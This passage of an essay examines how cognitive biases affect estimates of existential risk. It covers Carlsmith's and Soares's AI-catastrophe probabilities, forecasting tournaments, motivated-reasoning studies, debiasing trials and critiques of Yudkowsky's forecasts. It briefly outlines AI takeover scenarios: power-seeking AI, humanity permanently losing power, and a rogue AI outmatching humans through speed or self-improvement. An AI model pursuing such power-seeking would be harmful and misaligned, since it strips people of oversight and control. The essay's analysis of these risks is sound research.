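| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
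| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith tells readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Soares thinks that splitting the risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities itself lowers the estimate. People who want to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so an argument with *n* steps comes out at roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three steps and 1 in 64 for six. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a shorter version that has only three premises, which Soares thought helped a little. Carlsmith also listed the ways things could turn out fine, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He did this mainly because people may think it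 wise to give any claim a low probability, whatever it says. Soares replied that the list did not address his concern, since six ways to survive at 50% each give a 63 in 64 chance of survival. He wanted to see survival written as a chain of requirements as well. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. At 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

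Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three is missing. If it does so 30% of the time, the total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, roughly twice the 22.5% from the chain.

Yudkowsky had already named the general error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages and his chance on prediction markets was 74%, whereas two more stages at 50% would make it 25%. Yudkowsky thinks people make this error because they don't imagine thoroughly enough how the world would look if all the earlier stages had happened, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%.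 Anyone can then make an event look unlikely by adding stages. He had first called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", which Loosemore had used ten years earlier as the title of a different complaint against Yudkowsky.

One surprising election result can't prove that a method is bad, and Yudkowsky grants that a low estimate for Trump might have been reasonable at the start. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and some readers thought Yudkowsky had insinuated mistakes without showing any. Another reader found a good example of the kind of mistake he meant. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely reason would be that cryonics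 had become big and successful, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop a way of reviving people. Making that sort of adjustment for thirty steps in a row is very hard.

Good forecasters break questions into parts. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes how Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in its forecasting programme from May to September, does this. So multiplying the probabilities of the parts is fine if the numbers are right. But Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that a bad multiplication may sound more persuasive to people who have read about overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy, both of which Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter covers.

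Soares later set out the chain for survival in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which lists over a dozen things that have to go right with artificial general intelligence (AGI), from a leading organisation having enough time to its staff noticing warning signs. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He admits that the items are correlated and that some can substitute for others, so survival is more likely than the product of their individual probabilities. His confidence comes from his view that humanity is bad at handling such problems in general, as he believes it was with COVID-19. A commenter pointed out that Soares had also assumed, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat us. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defends part of that assumption with another disjunctive argument, that any one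 of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, might be enough for an AI to quickly outperform humans.

Soares is right that the answer can depend on which outcome is broken into a chain of steps, and that later steps often deserve high probabilities once the earlier ones have happened. But some arguments do have several parts, as Carlsmith says. For AI to cause a catastrophe, it has to arrive, it has to be hard to make safe, and people have to fail to cope, and a sensible person could doubt any of these separately. Carlsmith's shorter version of his argument also gave about 5%, although he admits he was used to thinking in six premises.

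The number of steps probably isn't the main reason Carlsmith and Soares disagree. If Carlsmith used Soares's figures for only the third and fifth premises, his estimate would rise from 5% to 27%. Those premises are about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could contain the damage, and research on the conjunction fallacy won't settle either question.

### The forecasting tournament

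In his chapter, Yudkowsky asked for experiments on how people think about existential risks. The largest forecasting tournament on the subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another.

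According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups differed most over AI. Experts put the chance that it causes extinction at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that months of argument hardly narrowed their disagreement.

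Bias could make experts' estimates of extinction risk too high or superforecasters' estimates too low, and either could explain the gap between them. People who already worry about a danger are more likely to become experts on it, and Carlsmith says much the same about his own friends and colleagues. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next few months or years, when the world mostly stays as it is, so they may underestimate the chance of drastic change.

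The wording of the question can change estimates by far more than the gap between the groups. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5%. It later gave people from the same sample some examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. Their answers fell by about six orders of magnitude, which would turn a chance of one in 20 into about one in 20 million.

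This looks like anchoring. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who means "extremely unlikely" may write 1%. But the examples of rare events could also have acted as anchors and lowered the answers. The test shows that the public's figures are close to meaningless, but it doesn't show which set of answers is closer to the truth. Experts and superforecasters had months to think and had to defend their numbers, so the wording might affect them less.

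In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check of the forecasts on the first 38 of its 172 questions to be resolved. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of these outcomes, an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, happened in July 2025. The experts had given it a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

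Even so, the experts were only about as accurate as the superforecasters across all the questions. Both groups overestimated green technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

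The institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they had been about extinction. This is unsurprising, because accuracy scores barely distinguish between small probabilities when the event doesn't happen. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 0.1% chance over three years, another gives it 1%, and nothing happens. A common scoring rule penalises people by the square of their error, which is 0.000001 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Both scores are excellent, although the second person thought the disaster ten times more likely. The next batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

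In another project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions that could change their minds by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Again, neither side moved much. They were much closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, a broader category that also includes large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics put that chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would happen, which none of the biases in Yudkowsky's chapter obviously explains.

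Audiences can give much higher estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went on unimpeded. These people had chosen to attend and had just heard the argument, and one of the researchers had co-written the book. Because the 70% applies only if nobody slows AI down, it also isn't comparable with the tournament's 3%.

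### Zebras and football

A person can estimate the probability of extinction correctly and still not think extinction uniquely terrible. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this in 2019 with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference in badness is greater between the first and second outcomes than between the second and third.

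Parfit thought losing the last survivors was by far the greater loss, because it also means losing every future generation. Only about 23% of people in one of the main experiments agreed, although most thought extinction should be prevented. The share rose to nearly half when the question was about zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. It reached about 77% when people read that survivors would build a utopia.

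Some of this comes from inattention. People think about the billions of deaths and forget what would have come afterwards, and they change their answer when reminded. But someone who has thought about future generations and concludes that it harms nobody if they never exist hasn't misjudged a probability. Carlsmith's sixth premise is also partly a value judgment, because whether it would be a catastrophe for humans to lose power permanently depends on what future the AI systems would create and on what one counts as good.

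A reporter for The New Atlantis made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's 2009 talk. People disagree about what the existential threats are, the reporter wrote, and setting priorities among them is a job for politics and persuasion because it involves values "beyond the reach of mere rationality". The reporter also defended spending on football, arguing that a society that put all its money into preventing disasters would lose sight of what it lives for.

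Nobody had proposed spending all the money. One reader compared the matter to home insurance, which costs homeowners a little and leaves them plenty to enjoy. A better reply is that probabilities matter as well as values, and people can get the probabilities wrong whatever they value. Even people who care most about football need the world to survive. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a related inconsistency in people who would be horrified at the destruction of Paris but discuss human extinction calmly, although it would also kill everyone in Paris. Still, the reporter has a point, because none of this settles how much football people should give up for a small reduction in risk.

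People also make mistakes when the goal isn't in dispute. Researchers at Princeton asked 2,072 people to divide resources among several existential risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If the chance is 50% for one risk and 90% for another, the overall chance is 45%. Adding ten percentage points to the first raises the total to 54%, while adding ten to the second raises it only to 50%. The participants responded sensibly to how much good their spending would do, but they put too little into the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, even when the researchers framed the problem in terms of survival.

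## Whether learning about biases improves judgement

The new framing in the Princeton study and the explicit warning in the drawbridge study did little to correct people's judgement. Yudkowsky still thinks it is better to know about biases, because otherwise we walk into "the whirling helicopter blades of life". But he thinks this knowledge does harm when people apply it only to their opponents.

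Yudkowsky's first examples of the harm are people he knew. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, he recalls telling his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should be just as sceptical of herself, but she said this was great and she would use it all the time. An acquaintance who learned about overconfidence declared that experts couldn't be trusted, then made an elaborate and shaky forecast of his own. Yudkowsky also told him about disconfirmation bias. The next time they disagreed, the man accused Yudkowsky of being a sophisticated arguer without pointing out a flaw in his argument.

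### Guns and affirmative action

Yudkowsky's experimental evidence comes from *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), in which the American political scientists Taber and Lodge describe two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students. In the first part of each, students saw a board of 16 hidden arguments on one issue, labelled with sources such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns, and could open eight. In the second part, they rated the strength of four arguments on each side of the other issue while a computer secretly timed their reading. Taber and Lodge told everyone to be even-handed and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

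Many of the students weren't even-handed. Opponents of gun control who knew a lot about politics opened, on average, six arguments from their own side and two from the other. Students who knew the most or felt most strongly spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When the second group wrote down their thoughts, they made far more comments on these arguments than on ones they agreed with, and nearly all of these comments were hostile. A reader who does this remembers mostly support for their existing view, so a balanced set of arguments can push two sides further apart.

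Taber and Lodge also predicted a sophistication effect, in which people who know more about politics are more biased because they can think of more objections to unwelcome arguments. They measured knowledge with a 17-question quiz that asked, for example, what proportion of Congress can override a presidential veto. The table shows how strongly students' existing attitudes predicted their ratings of the arguments. Zero means attitudes made no difference, and higher numbers mean students favoured their own side more.

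| Issue and experiment | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, experiment 1 | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Affirmative action, experiment 2 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gun control, experiment 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gun control, experiment 2 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The effect was statistically significant in both experiments for affirmative action, but for gun control it was absent in the first and only marginal in the second. Each group had only 17 to 24 students, so the results are not very precise. The effect was more consistent when students chose what to read. Yudkowsky, citing an earlier version of the research, writes that the experiments confirmed all six of the researchers' predictions, which slightly overstates the evidence for this one.

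It can be rational to examine unwelcome evidence more closely. A physicist who reads a claim to have built a perpetual motion machine should look hard for the mistake. Taber and Lodge accept that a carefully considered attitude may deserve more trust than a new argument from a political opponent. They are less sympathetic to people who avoid the other side's arguments altogether, or who distort everything they read to fit their own views.

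This experiment also doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion. Taber and Lodge measured political knowledge, such as how Congress overrides a veto, rather than knowledge of confirmation bias. They didn't teach anyone about biases, so they couldn't find out whether such teaching makes people more stubborn. Yudkowsky extrapolates that it does and supports this with his own anecdotes.

### Better at arithmetic

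Dan Kahan and colleagues tested a similar idea with numerical skill instead of political knowledge. They gave people made-up data about gun control that were easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But the proportions are

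223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 75%

107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 84%

so crime rose less often in the cities with gun control. Kahan's team found that people who were good with numbers did better on such problems when the right answer suited their politics, but no better when it didn't. They seemed to be using their skill only when they needed it to defend their side.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and added four other issues, including immigration and taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, so political bias was present. But numerical skill helped just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. On gun control, the issue in the original experiment, skill tended to help more with unwelcome answers, and political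 bias was clear only among the less numerate half. Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful replication by an independent team before theirs, six failures and three mixed results.

Another experiment, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, found that more numerate people were better at telling two fictitious studies apart. Numeracy didn't significantly change how far people favoured their own side, though the data were too weak to rule out an effect. By contrast, the review *From political to democratic sophistication* cites several studies, including Taber and Lodge's, as evidence that politically sophisticated people are especially prone to motivated reasoning.

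These results count against the broad idea that better reasoning tools mostly help people fool themselves. In the largest of these tests, people with better tools were more accurate even when they disliked the answer. They were still biased, but no more than anyone else. The results don't refute Taber and Lodge, though, because being good with fractions is different from knowing many political arguments.

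Yudkowsky's worry about people applying knowledge of biases to others has some more direct support. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), 653 people read short descriptions of biases and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average respondent showed each one. They gave themselves an average of 4.20 and others 4.73, and rated themselves as less biased on all 14 biases. For confirmation bias, the averages were 4.16 and 4.80.

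However, Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of this comes from how researchers ask the question. Researchers describe the bias as one that people in general have. Anyone who believes this has to give the average respondent a high rating for the bias, but can reasonably remain unsure about themselves.

### What training achieves

Yudkowsky doesn't think trying harder is enough to overcome a bias. In one experiment he cites, researchers in China offered people the equivalent of three months' salary, and he notes that such incentives usually fail to remove a bias. People make these mistakes because they don't know how to do better, and they would still have to learn how even if the survival of humanity depended on it.

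The chapter includes one result on whether learning about a bias improves judgement. In a second experiment, Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values. They then scored the answers, explained calibration at length and told the participants how badly earlier participants had done. On a new set of questions, the share of true values outside the ranges fell from 34% to 19%. With perfect calibration it would have been 2%, so the training removed a little under half of the excess.

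That is a large improvement, but it would still not be safe to rely on the expert on Substance P. If the misses fall equally above and below the range, a trained person's lower bound is still wrong almost one time in ten, when it should be wrong one time in a hundred. People can also do better on this test just by learning to give wider ranges, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than good judgement.

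For biases in general, the best summary is Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students, and combined the results of 41 of them into an average effect of *g* = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.39. The measure is

*g* = (average score with training − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

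with a small correction for sample size. If typical scores on a 20-question test are spread around 10 with a standard deviation of 4, an effect of 0.26 is worth about one extra correct answer. Put another way, if the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, when without any effect it would be 50%.

Even this may be too optimistic, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias (meaning flaws in how researchers ran or reported it) and saw some risk that journals had not published trials that found no benefit. They also don't know whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom or carries over to real decisions.

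The average also hides differences between teaching methods and between biases that matter for the chapter. Members of the team wrote in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that educational games worked better than lectures, and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback but confirmation bias hardly changed. Students could understand confirmation bias well and still look for support for what they already believed.

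Yudkowsky's safeguard of teaching confirmation bias before overconfidence may be weak if confirmation bias barely responds to teaching. His warning about confirmation bias might still make people fairer in how they use other lessons, but testing that would need a separate experiment. Researchers could teach people about overconfidence with or without the warning, then have them judge arguments on both sides of an issue they care about.

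A chapter is also much closer to a lecture than to a game. Yudkowsky puts several of the experimental questions to his readers before giving the results, so they can catch themselves making the error, but he can't tell them how they did over dozens of attempts. He writes that the chapter's purpose is to make people curious to learn more, and he doesn't claim that reading it is enough.

### An hour of training

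The most encouraging evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The questions were about real events, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that forecasters randomly assigned to less than an hour of training were 6 to 11% more accurate than those assigned to none.

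They measured accuracy with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors. When an event happens, a forecast of 62% scores roughly 10% better than a forecast of 60%. This gain is small, but it takes very few resources to achieve, and a government that makes thousands of such judgements would be foolish to turn it down.

The training covered common biases, but it also taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average independent estimates and to revise their forecasts as evidence came in. The result therefore doesn't show that the improvement came from knowing the names of biases. Mellers and colleagues also found that people forecast better in teams, and when the organisers grouped the best forecasters together.

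Risk researchers could use all of these methods, but they would have more difficulty getting feedback. Tournament forecasters get it within months. Someone who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 can practise on questions that resolve sooner, but the skill may not carry over.

### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

Yudkowsky could himself be treated as a test case, since he has probably spent more time on biases than nearly anyone in these trials. He disowns his old forecast of a 90% chance of artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025. Whether it came true depends on what he meant by artificial intelligence, which he doesn't define there. It did if he meant a program that can hold a fluent conversation and write working code, but not if he meant one that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

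He disowned it because he could no longer see how he had arrived at such a narrow range, and that criticism holds whatever happened by 2025.

Yudkowsky says his worries about biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI reversed because he worked through the problems in much greater detail. That is a better argument for learning about the technologies than for learning about biases.

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel looked at Yudkowsky's record much less kindly. By then Yudkowsky was saying in public that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought some people were giving this too much weight just because it came from him. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel lists predictions that he considers dramatic and overconfident:

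- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power building an AI that would rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world.
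- In the early 2010s he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied heavily on theorems about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AI would behave, and Garfinkel thinks later critics showed that they imply little or nothing about this.

Garfinkel counts only the first two predictions as fairly clear misses. Both come from before Yudkowsky circulated the chapter in 2006, and he was about 20 when he made the first. The other three are open to dispute. The lack of clear misses among the later predictions is weak evidence that learning about biases cured him of the worst errors, because he had also grown older and these predictions are harder to check. In the 2008 debate, held the year the chapter came out, he described a scenario with several specific details of the kind that, according to the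 chapter, should count against a forecast. Garfinkel adds, though, that in some other respects Yudkowsky's views in that debate were more reasonable than Hanson's.

Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thinks the selection is fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. But we can't tell from a list of misses how often someone is right. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 200 forecasts at 90% confidence will get about 20 wrong, which is enough to fill a critical blog post.

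Garfinkel's last complaint is that, as far as he knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Yudkowsky had disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel thinks he did so mainly because he had been slow to see the danger of AI, not because he had been overconfident. Garfinkel doesn't mention the chapter's passage on the 90% forecast, where Yudkowsky admits to this kind of overconfidence about a very similar prediction, so the complaint is too strong. It is fairer if it means that Yudkowsky's later confidence shows little sign that he learned from them.

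The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that a mixed record comes with doing original work, and that most people without one have never made a big claim. He added that hindsight bias makes it hard to appreciate how much worse the rest of us would have been at inventing the arguments about AI risk. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but said this was a separate question from whether to trust his probabilities. Garfinkel seems right about this. Hindsight can make Yudkowsky's early insights look too easy and his early mistakes too foolish, but we can't determine whether the risk is 5% or 99% by correcting for it.

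Ngo himself thought there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He would correct for that but still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight, because he thinks which ideas people take seriously matters more than the exact probabilities they assign. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the probabilities can matter enormously. Preventing an engineered pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of cases if the figure is below 50%. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand. In the newsletter Future Matters, the editors broadly sided with Garfinkel and suspected that a more systematic study would support him, though they found some of the objections to his method plausible.

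Applying Yudkowsky's own 20 to 1 discount to AI makes Shah's point easier to see. The discount should apply because nobody has actuarial data or a well-confirmed model for AI more capable than humans. It lowers a 99.99% chance of catastrophe to about 95%. Catastrophe would still be very likely, but humanity's chance of survival would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 20, which would justify much more work on other dangers.

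Yudkowsky's forecasting record shows that someone can know the research on overconfidence very well and still make forecasts that sympathetic colleagues consider overconfident. It can't show whether the knowledge helped, because nobody can observe the forecasts he would have made without it. It also doesn't settle whether his present view of AI is wrong, because that depends on the arguments for it.

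Yudkowsky has not become more tentative since. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, states its conclusion in the title. The claim is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, and the two want governments to make sure nobody does. The only result anyone could ever record for this forecast is a miss. If nobody builds such an AI, the prediction is never tested, and if somebody does and the book is right, no one will be left to record it.
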